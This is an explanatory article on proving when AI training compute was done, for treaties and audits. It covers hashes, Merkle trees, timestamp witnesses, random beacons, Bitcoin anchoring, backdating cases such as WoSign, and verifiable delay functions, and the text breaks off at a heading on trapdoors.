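# Proving when AI computing was done and when its rules changed: cryptographic timing and tamper-resistant hardware

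## What compute records are and what it means to date them

Training a modern AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, through days or months of calculation on thousands of specialised chips. Governments and researchers measure this calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They use the total as a rough proxy for the model's capability, and several laws and treaty proposals impose duties or bans based on FLOP totals. Some of these rules treat work done before their start date differently from work done after it.

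A compute record is a log, snapshot, certificate or rule file that shows what AI chips did or which rules applied to them. Dating a record means giving someone who does not trust its keeper good reason to believe when it was created. The methods come from cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware.

### A disputed training run

The date a model was trained can determine which rules apply to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty between the United States, China and other states, which no government has adopted. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Models trained before it took effect could stay in use, but any further training run on one of them would have to stay below 10^23 FLOP.

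Suppose an operator with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips has trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit for new runs. The operator says the run ended ten days before the agreement took effect, but a rival state suspects it continued for some days afterwards. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision the draft uses for counting. If the cluster reaches 40% of that rate, it performs about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and finishes the run in under twelve days. It would use up the 10^23 FLOP allowance for later training in about seven hours. The rival state therefore needs to know when the run ended to within hours, and it can't rely on a date in a file the operator could have edited.

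The word "ended" also needs a precise definition. The draft's definitions do not specify when a model counts as created, and other rules depend on other events. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. That deadline depends on when the model was placed on the market, not on when its training ended.

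### The records and the people who ask for them

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes such disputes as being between a prover, whose computing is in question, and a verifier, whom the prover must convince. Within a country, the verifier is usually a regulator and the prover a company. Between states, the verifier may be a rival government or an international body. Shavit assumes the prover will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, which excludes open defiance but allows for extensive forgery.

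At present, verifiers mostly take the prover's word. The EU AI Act requires providers to document the computing that went into a model and its training time (*AI Act Documents*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU rules, the British voluntary scheme and a US executive order that was revoked in January 2025. All three relied on self-reported compute figures, and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

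Outside auditors in the United States may soon need to check the dates on company records too. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also promised minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These commitments concern model safety, not chip logs as such. But an auditor who arrives in March and must judge whether a standard was in place on 31 January has the same difficulty as the rival state, because the company keeps the file and wrote the date on it.

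Cloud companies already collect data on chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, Ansari notes, though each company sees only its own customers and nobody collects such data for privately owned clusters. Other records have only been proposed. Shavit proposes that chips log traces of the weights in their memory, and that operators keep a transcript a verifier could use to check the run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a small auditable processor, called the guarantee processor, beside each AI chip. It would issue receipts for work done, and could enforce a file of rules and block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update about every three months.

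| Record | What it holds | A question about its date |
|---|---|---|
| Chip usage log | Chip-hours, power draw, network traffic, operation counts | Was the cluster busy after the limit took effect? |
| Weight snapshot | The weights in a chip's memory at a random moment, or a fingerprint of them | Does this stage of training fall before the limit? |
| Training transcript | Training data, settings and intermediate weights | Did the operator write it during the run or reconstruct it later? |
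| Compute receipt | A signed count of the operations behind a result | To which reporting period does the work belong? |
| Rule file | The limits that a chip enforces | Which version applied during the run? |
| Firmware version | The low-level software that controls the chip and its logging | Did the owner update on time, or on the eve of an inspection? |
| Licence | Permission to run certain workloads until an expiry date | Was it valid when the run began? |

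### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and even a small change to the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware hashes the weights in memory and keeps only the hash. Months later, the verifier asks the prover for the weights and hashes them again. If the two hashes match, the prover has handed over the original weights.

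A hash used this way is a commitment, which fixes a record's content without revealing it. If the record is short, however, a verifier might be able to guess it. A licence may have only a few hundred possible expiry dates, so the verifier could hash each one and compare the results with the commitment. The prover prevents this by adding a long random value to the record before hashing it, and discloses that value along with the record. A commitment also doesn't preserve the record itself. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, has to assume separately that nobody can alter a posted commitment and that the provider keeps the evidence behind it available. If the operator loses the weights, the verifier has nothing to check against the hash.

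A digital signature ties a record to a signer. The signer uses a private key to compute a short value from the record, and anyone can use the matching public key, which the signer publishes, to check that the private key signed exactly this content. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing a set of claims about a training run, including its start and end times, and binding them to the hash of the finished model. A dishonest operator then cannot move the claims to another model without detection. But the signature does not prove when the run ended, because the signer enters the end time and can put last year's date into a file today.

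Large training runs produce too many records to publish a separate hash of each. A Merkle tree reduces them to a single hash. The operator hashes every record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. To show later that one record out of a million belongs to the tree, the operator supplies that record and about twenty other hashes from the tree, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, uses such trees and signed roots. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training the model builds a tree at the end of each pass through the data from that pass's checkpoints, the saved states of the model, and puts the root on a public ledger. A random draw selects which segments of the run a verifier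 will repeat, but only after the root is published.

A nonce is a random value used once. The verifier sends it with a question, and the prover must include it in the signed answer. Since the prover could not have guessed the nonce, the answer cannot be a replay of an earlier answer.

Attestation combines these pieces inside a device. The chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. When a verifier sends a nonce, the chip hashes the firmware it is running and signs the hash together with the nonce. The verifier learns which software is on the chip without visiting it, as long as the key is still secret. Shavit doubts that this holds against a state with unlimited physical access to its own chips, so adds inspections for signs of tampering. Petrie and colleagues would seal the chip in an enclosure that erases the key if someone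 tampers with it.

### Six claims about time

A statement such as "the run ended before the limit" bundles together several claims about time, and they need different evidence.

*The record existed by a given time.* The operator in the dispute could settle much of it if it had given a hash of the final weights to an independent witness before the agreement took effect. Nobody can hash a file that does not exist yet, so the hash would show that the weights existed by then. Further training would have changed the weights and therefore the hash, so a model that still matches the hash has not been trained since. This kind of evidence is called a timestamp, and the operator must obtain it at the time because no later calculation can replace it.

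*The record did not exist before a given time.* This matters when the prover might have prepared something too early. If a chip must report every month that it runs the current rule file, its owner might collect a year's worth of signed reports in one afternoon and then load other rules. A fresh nonce in each request prevents this. So does a random value from a beacon, a public source whose output nobody could predict. A beacon can also convince people outside the exchange. Both methods date only the signed package as a whole, which can still contain older data.

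*One event preceded another.* Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts. If the record of the first checkpoint contains the hash of the signed approval, the approval came before the record, and no clock is needed to show this. This establishes the order of the records but not of the events, since the operator might have trained for a week before writing the checkpoint record. A stricter rule could require the operator to derive the model's random starting weights from the approval's hash. The verifier would then repeat the first steps of training to check that the run began from those weights.

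*At least this much time passed.* Suppose an authority orders a thirty-day pause in training, and the operator has to show that it did not resume early. Dates from outside sources can help show this. If the last checkpoint before the pause existed by time *t*₁, and the first record after it did not exist before *t*₂, then at least *t*₂ − *t*₁ passed between them. The operator could also use a clock sealed inside tamper-resistant hardware, or a verifiable delay function, which is a long calculation that nobody can shorten by adding processors. All three are evidence only of how much time passed, not of what the chips were doing in that time.

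*At most so much time passed.* A verifier may want log entries to leave the data centre within an hour, so that the operator has little time to invent them. If an entry contains a random value that first appeared at noon, and a witness receives the entry's hash by one o'clock, the entry must have been completed within that hour. A long calculation can't prove this kind of limit, because a prover can finish it and then wait.

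*Nothing is missing.* This is the hardest of the six claims to prove, and the one cryptography helps with least. Even if the operator's published model matches an early commitment, the operator may hold a second copy that it went on training. Petrie and colleagues suggest compute accounting, in which the operator produces receipts for all the work in its data centres and shows that they add up to the centres' total capacity, leaving no room for another large run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates this task from the search for undeclared data centres, where receipts from known chips can't help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions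 have no known owner.

### Steps, seconds and false records

Cryptographic tools such as hashes and signatures contain no clock, but cryptography can show that somebody carried out a certain number of steps. If each step needs the result of the one before, a chain of *N* steps took at least *N*/*R* seconds, where *R* is the rate bound, the largest number of steps per second that any adversary can manage. Choosing *R* requires a judgement about hardware that no proof can supply. Suppose an honest operator's machine needs thirty days to complete a chain, and the fastest machine any adversary might own is three times as fast. The speed ratio is then 3, and the finished chain proves that at least ten days passed. Timestamps and sealed clocks measure time directly, but the verifier must trust the witness who issued the timestamp or the casing that protects the clock.

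An accurate date also does not make a record true. The operator could submit the hash of a usage log to an honest witness on the right day, and the log could still show an idle cluster when the chips were training at full load. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system that generates signed inventories of training runs, lets a verifier compare files with the hashes from the time of training. This exposes later changes but not entries that were wrong from the start, which is why *SciCheck* has verifiers repeat part of the calculation. Weights are a partial exception. A log is easy to invent, but getting a capable model's weights requires either doing the computing that produces them or copying them from someone who did. An early hash of such weights is therefore evidence that the work was already complete.

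A prover can also commit to several versions of the same log, one showing the run ending in February and another in March, and later open whichever helps its case in a dispute. All the timestamps would be genuine. The verifier can guard against this by accepting only a single numbered series of commitments from each operator and asking the operator to explain any it has not opened.

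## Fixing the earliest and latest date of a record

A verifier can date a record by tying it to two outside events, one that must have come before it and one that must have come after. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) gives a rule for each. A document is newer than any unpredictable event whose outcome it contains, and older than any observable event it causes, such as the publication of its hash. The operator of an AI cluster can use both rules by copying an unpredictable beacon value into each record and sending a hash of the record to a witness soon afterwards.

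### The latest date

The operator hashes each record, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and sends the root to a recipient outside the company. The recipient might be a timestamp authority, a service that adds the date and time to a hash and signs both. It might also be a group of witnesses, an append-only public log, or a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Bayer and colleagues proposed trees for this purpose because publishing one root covers any number of records, and proving that one of *N* records is in the tree takes only about log₂ *N* hashes.

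An authority that works alone can sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, solved much of this problem by linking the certificates in a chain. When the *n*-th request arrives, the service signs a certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client and yₙ is the hash that the client wants to date. The last part, Lₙ, comes from the certificate before it:

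Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

H is a hash function, so each link depends on all the earlier ones. After the next request comes in, the service gives the client the identity of that requester.

A rival state that doubts a certificate dated 10 February can ask the next client for its certificate, which must contain the disputed hash, and can continue to later clients for as long as it likes. To backdate a new hash to February, a service working in March would have to change certificates that other clients already hold. It can't postdate a certificate either, because the certificate must contain the requests that arrive just before the later date. The only fraud left is to invent a whole chain of certificates, with accomplices posing as clients, that is longer than the rival is willing to check.

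Publishing the chain's hash makes that fraud harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and publishes its current hash in the *New York Times*. An invented chain would have to end in the printed hash, and a forger can't alter all the copies of the newspaper that libraries keep. The chain only shows that a request came after one neighbour and before the next, so it dates a request precisely only if requests arrive often.

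Haber and Stornetta also described a scheme without a central service. A pseudorandom generator turns the record's hash into a list of *k* witnesses from a public directory, and each witness signs the hash with the time. If a fraction *ε* of the people listed are corrupt, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ different hashes to find one that selects only corrupt witnesses. With half the directory corrupt and *k* = 80, that is about 10²⁴ attempts. The scheme suits a large population of users, but the parties to an AI treaty with a dozen national witnesses could ask all of them to sign.

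### The earliest date

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST numbers, dates and signs each value and includes the hash of the previous one, so it can't replace an old value without detection. An operator can show that a record was finished no earlier than 09:17 by copying the 09:17 value into the record before hashing it.

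This holds only if nobody knew the value before it was published. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out that whoever owns a beacon, or breaks into its machine, can predict or influence its values. A Chinese verifier has little reason to believe that NIST would never give an American company the values in advance. The two states could instead each publish a value every minute, and the operator would include both values in the record. Each verifier would then have to trust only its own government's beacon.

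Chaining beacons together also gives some protection against later tampering, though it doesn't prevent a value from leaking before it is published. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a beacon at the University of Colorado that draws its randomness from a quantum experiment. Three parties divide the work, and each includes hashes from the others' chains in its own, so a party that wanted to change its past records would need the others to change theirs.

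### One day's log from 10,000 chips

If each chip in the treaty dispute's cluster of 10,000 H100s writes one usage record per minute, the cluster produces 14.4 million records a day. A single tree over all of them has 24 levels, and with 32-byte hashes the proof for one record takes 768 bytes. The whole tree contains about 28.8 million hashes and fills 0.9 gigabytes. Todd's *Stamp/Beacon Trees* puts the speed of an original Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, at over 200,000 hashes per second. At that rate, it would build the tree in a few minutes.

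A daily tree dates records imprecisely because a record from the morning has no witness until midnight. The operator can shorten this delay by using smaller trees. The table shows the result for a record written at 09:17, assuming that a witness receives each root within a minute of the tree's completion.

| One tree per | Records in the tree | Hashes in a proof | Size of a proof | Interval for the 09:17 record |
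|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 14,400,000 | 24 | 768 bytes | 09:17 to 00:01 (14 h 44 min) |
| Hour | 600,000 | 20 | 640 bytes | 09:17 to 10:01 (44 min) |
| Minute | 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 09:17 to 09:19 (2 min) |

With hourly trees, the procedure runs as follows:

1. At 09:17 the operator sends the newest beacon value to every chip. Chip 4,812 writes it into its record, along with its operation count and a long random value of its own, and hashes the result.
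2. At 10:00 the operator builds the tree from the hour's 600,000 hashes. It signs the root together with the number of records, the number of the hour and the hash of the previous hour's submission.
3. A witness receives this submission before 10:01, adds the time and returns a signed receipt.
4. Months later, a verifier asks for the record. The operator supplies it with 20 hashes, the position of each hash on the left or right of its pair, the submission and the receipt.
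5. The verifier recomputes the root, checks the signatures and looks up the beacon value in the public archive.

If the beacon released its value at time *t*₁ with a clock error of at most *e*₁, and the witness recorded the receipt at *t*₂ with an error of at most *e*₂, the record was finished between *t*₁ − *e*₁ and *t*₂ + *e*₂. If both clocks are accurate to within a second, the errors widen the 44-minute window by two seconds.

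A proof for chip 4,812 reveals the hash of the record next to it. Without the random value from step 1, the verifier could use that hash to guess what the neighbouring record contains.

Hash functions and signature schemes also weaken with age, which matters for a treaty that might last decades. Bayer and colleagues show that a keeper can renew a timestamp by timestamping the record and its old certificate together under a newer scheme before anyone breaks the old scheme. An earlier version of the method renewed only the certificate. That fails if somebody later learns to make two records with the same hash under the old function, because the certificate would then fit both.

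### Choosing who receives the hash

| Recipient | Precision of the latest date | Cost | What outsiders learn | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | Seconds or better | One signature per root | The authority sees when each client submits | The authority and its clock, though a published chain limits its lies |
| Consortium of witnesses | Seconds to minutes | Members must run and maintain equipment | Every member sees the submissions | Enough members to prevent a dishonest quorum |
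| Public log | Seconds for a promise, longer for proof of inclusion | A log operator and people to monitor it | Everyone sees the submissions | The log's clock, and monitors who compare what they see |
| Bitcoin blockchain | Two or three hours, almost certainly within a day | Close to nothing per root | Everyone sees a hash, which need not reveal whose it is | That no dishonest group has most of the network's computing power |

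Bitcoin timestamps require the least trust in particular people but are the least accurate. Participants called miners add a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and each block's header includes a time. OpenTimestamps, a free service, combines an unlimited number of hashes into one tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. Todd's *OpenTimestamps announcement* estimates that the time in a header is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizeable minority of miners try to falsify it. The 10,000-chip cluster would use up its treaty allowance for further training in about seven hours, so a three-hour error in the end date would allow substantial cheating. Todd's *Disposable Key Trusted Timestamping Design* (2017) accepts that dates accurate to within a day or two suit most purposes, but says that log entries also need a trusted timestamp.

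Bitcoin is more useful as a backup for another timestamping service. Miners must do a lot of computing to add each block, so rewriting old blocks means repeating that work faster than everyone else. Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner, in *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions*, describe this work as evidence of a block's age, and try to get similar evidence from sequential computation without a witness. If a timestamp authority records its chain in Bitcoin every evening, it can issue timestamps precise to the second during the day but can't forge a certificate dated last month.

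An operator can't simply use the public logs for website certificates, because those logs keep out spam by accepting only certificates from recognised issuers. A log for compute records would need its own operators and monitors. Its users should also wait for proof that their root is in the log. A certificate log first returns a signed timestamp, which is only a promise to add the entry soon, as the blog Educated Guesswork explains. In newer designs, users check the proof of inclusion instead, according to the cryptography engineer Valsorda.

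Two rival states may not agree on any outside authority. Maniatis and Baker's *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* describes a method that doesn't need one. Each state runs its own chain and regularly sends its latest hash to the other, which adds it to its chain and returns a receipt. Suppose states A and B exchange hashes every hour, and a company in B submits a root at 09:30. B's chain already contains the hash that A released at 09:00, so the root entered the chain after that. At 10:00, B sends A a new hash that depends on the root. A now knows, without trusting B's clock, that the root entered B's chain between 09:00 and 10:00 by A's own clock. However, A can date the root only to within an hour, even if B's chain dates it more precisely. More frequent exchanges would narrow that interval, and computing power is no obstacle. In Maniatis and Baker's tests, exchanges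 among a few hundred services took 2–8% of an ordinary PC's capacity.

A joint consortium could work too. If each state appoints five witnesses and a valid receipt needs eight signatures, every receipt has at least three from each state. But three witnesses from A can refuse to sign and leave a company in B without proof. The company should therefore also send the same root to a blockchain, where the miners can't tell whose root it is and have no reason to block it.

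### Backdated receipts

Website certificates have already been backdated to escape a rule. Browsers rejected certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function, if they were dated 1 January 2016 or later, but issuers entered the date themselves. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, the issuer WoSign probably signed 67 certificates in January 2016 or later but dated them December 2015. Three of them contained signed timestamps from public logs. One was dated 20 December but contained a timestamp from 18 January. WoSign needed the timestamp before it could sign the certificate containing it, so it could not have signed that certificate in December. For the rest, Mozilla had to rely on circumstantial evidence such as odd patterns of issuance.

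The three timestamps worked as beacon values because WoSign could not have obtained them earlier. More than sixty suspect certificates had no such value, so there was no cryptographic proof against them. A rule on AI computing should therefore require a beacon value in every record.

A beacon value doesn't help if the operator wants to make a record look older and has a witness willing to lie. The false receipt may still conflict with the witness's published chain or with other witnesses' receipts. Requiring signatures from several witnesses means more of them must collude, provided they are independent. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, ask that witnesses not share operators, clock sources, network connections or signing keys in a way that lets one actor fabricate the history. Existing networks fall short. Transparency.dev's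 *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices held by separate custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so a rival state might reasonably count them as one witness.

If all the witnesses collude, their signatures are worthless, and only publication limits the damage. Witnesses who print their latest hash in newspapers every day can't backdate a new record to before yesterday's edition. A wrong timestamp isn't necessarily fraud, so a verifier should compare several witnesses before accusing anyone. *Oak 2022*, for example, is an incident report about incorrect timestamps on entries in a public certificate log.

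### Different logs for different parties

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees and show one to the regulator and the other to everyone else. Each tree passes every check when examined alone. The fraud is exposed when two people compare signed roots and find different hashes for the same number of entries, or when the operator can't prove that a later tree extends an earlier one.

In 2016, outside monitors found that the certificate log Izenpe had two trees under one key. Sleevi (2016) announced in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that Chrome would stop relying on the log's new timestamps from 30 May. Izenpe had innocently used the same key for a test log and the real one, but it could no longer prove that it had only ever added entries, as a participant wrote in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (2016).

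Independent witnesses can catch a split before anyone relies on it. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking that the new tree extends the old. The technical specification *tlog cosignature* defines a format for these signatures. Users accept a root only if *N* of *M* known witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of *N* witnesses have at least 2*N* − *M* members in common. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, at least five would have to sign both trees, which an honest witness never does. With a threshold of seven, the log operator could show different trees to two separate groups of seven witnesses, and both trees would get enough signatures.

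Even if states exchange hashes directly, B could show one chain to A and another to a third state, C. Maniatis and Baker found that this can leave C unable to place some of B's records in time, but can't change the proven order of events on honest chains. The companies that depend on B's service bear the loss, so they have good reason to insist on outside witnesses.

An honest log can also fail the check. In June 2021 a single flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, put a wrong hash into the certificate log Yeti 2022. The operator had already signed the root, so it couldn't repair the tree. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) counts seven earlier log failures. None of them affected web users, because browsers require certificates to have receipts from several logs. A compute operator should likewise send each root to at least two logs,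 and a treaty should not treat every inconsistency as cheating.

### Conflicting versions and missing records

An operator who expects a dispute can also commit to conflicting logs and later reveal only the convenient one. In Todd's example of a colleague's disputed chat message, anyone who knew at the time which words would matter could have timestamped two conflicting transcripts. If the operator sent each version to a different service, or sent them anonymously to Bitcoin, the verifier may not find out about the versions that the operator keeps hidden.

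A single numbered series of commitments prevents this only if the parties agree beforehand which log counts. They name one, accept one submission per cluster per hour, and ignore timestamps from anywhere else. Everyone can then see if a cluster has two submissions for the same hour. Bitcoin can enforce a similar rule with what Todd's *Commitments and Single-Use Seals* calls a single-use seal. The operator announces in advance which coin it will spend to publish a given hour's root. Because the network doesn't let anyone spend a coin twice, only one root can count for that hour.

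One root can still cover two contradictory records for the same chip. To prevent this, the rules can give each chip's record for each minute a fixed position in the tree. In the hourly tree, the record of chip 4,812 for 09:17 would always be at position 174,812 (17 × 10,000 + 4,812). The left and right turns in a proof show the record's position, so the verifier can reject a record from any other position. A chip that was switched off still gets an explicit entry at its position.

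Fixed places also expose omissions. The verifier knows that an hour has 600,000 places and can ask for the records at a random sample of them. If the operator has left out 1% of the records, a sample of 500 will include at least one missing record with a probability of over 99%, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is below 0.01. A missing submission is even easier to notice because the next number in the series doesn't arrive. These checks don't show what happened in the gap, and an operator can blame a network failure, so the agreement needs a rule for outages, such as requiring the chips to stop or allowing an inspector to visit. A complete tree covers only the chips on the register, so it wouldn't reveal a hidden cluster.

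The hourly deadline helps against both tricks, because an operator that must commit within 44 minutes has to choose its account of events before it knows which one would help it in a later dispute. It can still commit to a false account, and the same is true if the numbered series contains versions of a chip's rule file instead of usage records.

### Old work with a new beacon value

The narrow interval in the worked example applies only to the record, but the computing behind it may be much older. Suppose an operator trains a permitted model in January and keeps the intermediate weights. In February it uses the chips for a banned run. As an alibi, it releases the January weights hour by hour, each file with a fresh beacon value attached, and an honest witness dates every one. All the checks succeed, and the hashes and receipts contain no evidence that the weights were computed in January.

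Yesmukhanov and Tlessova analyse the same attack on delay functions and conclude that the fresh value has to be part of the computation's input. A timestamp added afterwards shows only when the result was published. In training, the operator could use each hour's beacon value to set the order of the training data. A verifier who repeated a short stretch of training could then tell that weights from January did not match the data order for February.

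This requires computing time and access to the training data from the verifier, and it dates only the stretches that somebody repeats. It also fails for records without an input to vary. A power reading from January stays the same if someone attaches a February beacon value to it, so proving its date depends on the meter or on a clock that the owner can't reset.

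## Proving that time has passed with sequential computation

Beacons and witnesses can date a record only if the operator used them at the time. A long calculation can give some evidence of elapsed time without any outside party. Provided nobody knows a shortcut, a chain of *T* sequential steps takes at least *T*/*R* seconds, where *R* is the rate bound in steps per second. The method is practical only if a verifier can check the result without repeating weeks of work. The best-studied calculation of this kind is repeated squaring.

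### Repeated squaring and time-lock puzzles

Take a number *x*, square it, divide by a fixed number *N* and keep only the remainder. Then do the same to the remainder, *T* times in all. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the final result is

y = x^(2^T) mod N

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. With *N* = 77, *x* = 2 and *T* = 5, the chain is 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4. For example, 16² = 256, which leaves 25 after subtracting 3 × 77. The result is *y* = 4.

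In a real system, *N* is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Without the primes, no one knows how to get the result much faster than by doing all the squarings in order. Extra processors can split a little of the work within each squaring, but they can't start the next squaring until the current one is done.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, used this calculation to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a computer has worked for a chosen time. The sender encrypts the message with a random key and hides the key by adding *x*^(2^*T*) mod *N* to it. In the example with 77, a sender whose key is 30 publishes 34. The solver squares five times, gets 4 and subtracts it from 34 to recover 30. The sender doesn't have to wait, because they know the primes and can calculate the result directly. They then erase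 the primes.

To choose *T*, the sender multiplies the desired delay by the number of squarings per second the solver's machine can perform. Rivest and colleagues acknowledged that the delay is approximate because computers differ in speed, and they recommended trusted agents where exact timing is essential. The delay also begins only when someone starts computing, so a ten-year puzzle left untouched for five years opens about five years late. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best suited to delays of less than a month. Rivest gave the talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* shortly after one person, and then a separate team, solved LCS35, a public puzzle of this type.

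A time-lock puzzle is poor evidence for a third party because only the sender, who knows the secret primes, can check an answer quickly. Anyone else has to repeat the squarings.

### Hash chains and verifiable delay functions

A chain of hashes avoids the need for a secret. The prover hashes a starting value, hashes the result, and so on. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the verifier has to repeat the work. The prover can make checking faster by publishing intermediate values, which let the verifier check segments of the chain in parallel. If the prover divides a thirty-day chain into 10,000 segments, a verifier with 10,000 processors as fast as the prover's can check them all in under five minutes, though the total computing is still thirty processor-days.

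Checking a random sample of segments would take less computation but would be unsafe. A prover with two machines could invent a value for the middle of the chain and calculate both halves at once, finishing in fifteen days. Only the segment that ends at the invented value would be wrong, and a sample of 100 segments would miss it 99% of the time.

A verifiable delay function (VDF) adds a short proof that covers the whole chain. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, define it as three algorithms:

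- **Setup** takes a security level and the number of steps *T*, and produces public parameters. For repeated squaring, these include *N*.
- **Eval** takes the parameters and an input *x*, and produces a result *y* and a proof *π*. It needs about *T* sequential steps.
- **Verify** takes the parameters, *x*, *y* and *π*, and accepts or rejects.

Verify must be fast even for long delays, so its running time may grow only with the number of digits in *T*. Eval must be sequential, meaning that an adversary with many processors can't find *y* in much less time than *T* steps take, even after studying the parameters at length before seeing *x*. The result must also be unique, so that nobody can get the verifier to accept a different *y* for the same *x*. Uniqueness matters in a lottery, where a prover with two valid results could choose the one that wins. A verifier who only wants evidence of elapsed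 time doesn't need uniqueness.

### Wesolowski's proof with small numbers

Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, found a proof for repeated squaring that consists of a single number. The prover first announces *y*. The verifier then picks a random prime *ℓ*, and both consider what happens when 2^*T* is divided by it:

2^T = qℓ + r, with 0 ≤ r < ℓ

Substituting this into the exponent gives

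x^(2^T) = x^(qℓ + r) = (x^q)^ℓ · x^r

The prover sends *π* = *x*^*q* mod *N*. The verifier calculates *r* and accepts if *π*^*ℓ* · *x*^*r* = *y* mod *N*.

In the example, suppose the verifier picks the prime 5. Since 2⁵ = 32 = 6 × 5 + 2, the quotient *q* is 6 and the remainder *r* is 2. The proof is *π* = 2⁶ = 64. To check it, the verifier calculates 64⁵ mod 77, which is 1, and multiplies by 2² to get 4, the claimed result.

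Such a small case saves no work, but for a billion squarings the verifier can find *r* with about 30 multiplications and then needs only two short exponentiations. The prover has more to do, because *q*, like 2^*T*, would have hundreds of millions of digits. It avoids writing out *q* by doing long division one binary digit at a time. It starts with *r* = 1 and *π* = 1. At each step it doubles *r* and divides by *ℓ*, which gives a quotient digit *b* of 0 or 1 and a remainder that becomes the new *r*. It then replaces *π* with *π*² · *x*^*b*.

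| Step | Squaring chain | 2*r* | Digit *b* | New *r* | New *π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 64 |

The prover can't fill in the right-hand columns during the squaring, because it learns *ℓ* only after announcing *y*. Done naively, the proof would take longer than the chain itself. But Boneh and colleagues show that if the prover saves *s* values along the chain, *s* processors can calculate the proof about *s* times as fast. They suggest 100 as a reasonable value for *s*, in which case the proof adds about 1% to the total time.

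The prover must announce *y* before learning the prime. A prover who knew in advance that the prime would be 5 could pick any proof, such as 3, and announce *y* = 3⁵ × 2² = 48 mod 77. The check would succeed even though 48 is wrong. When no verifier is available to pick the prime, the prover derives it by hashing *N*, *x*, *y* and *T*, so changing *y* changes the prime too. A cheating prover can then try many false results in private, so the prime has to be longer. Boneh and colleagues give an attack on 128-bit primes that needs only about 2⁶⁴ operations, and they call for 256-bit primes.

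A cheat who can't predict the prime *ℓ* would have to calculate an *ℓ*-th root modulo *N* to defend a false *y*. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible without the factors of *N*. The one exception is that negating both the proof and the result preserves the equation, so in the example the proof 13 (−64 mod 77) passes for the false result 73 (−4 mod 77). Practical schemes close this gap by treating each number and its negative as the same value.

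In Pietrzak's alternative proof, the prover reveals the middle value of the chain. The two parties then use a random number from the verifier to combine the claims about the two halves into one claim of half the length. They repeat this until one squaring remains. For 2³⁰ squarings, the proof contains 30 numbers, compared with one in Wesolowski's, but the prover can produce it faster. Its security rests on an assumption that is no stronger than Wesolowski's and may be weaker.

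### The trapdoor

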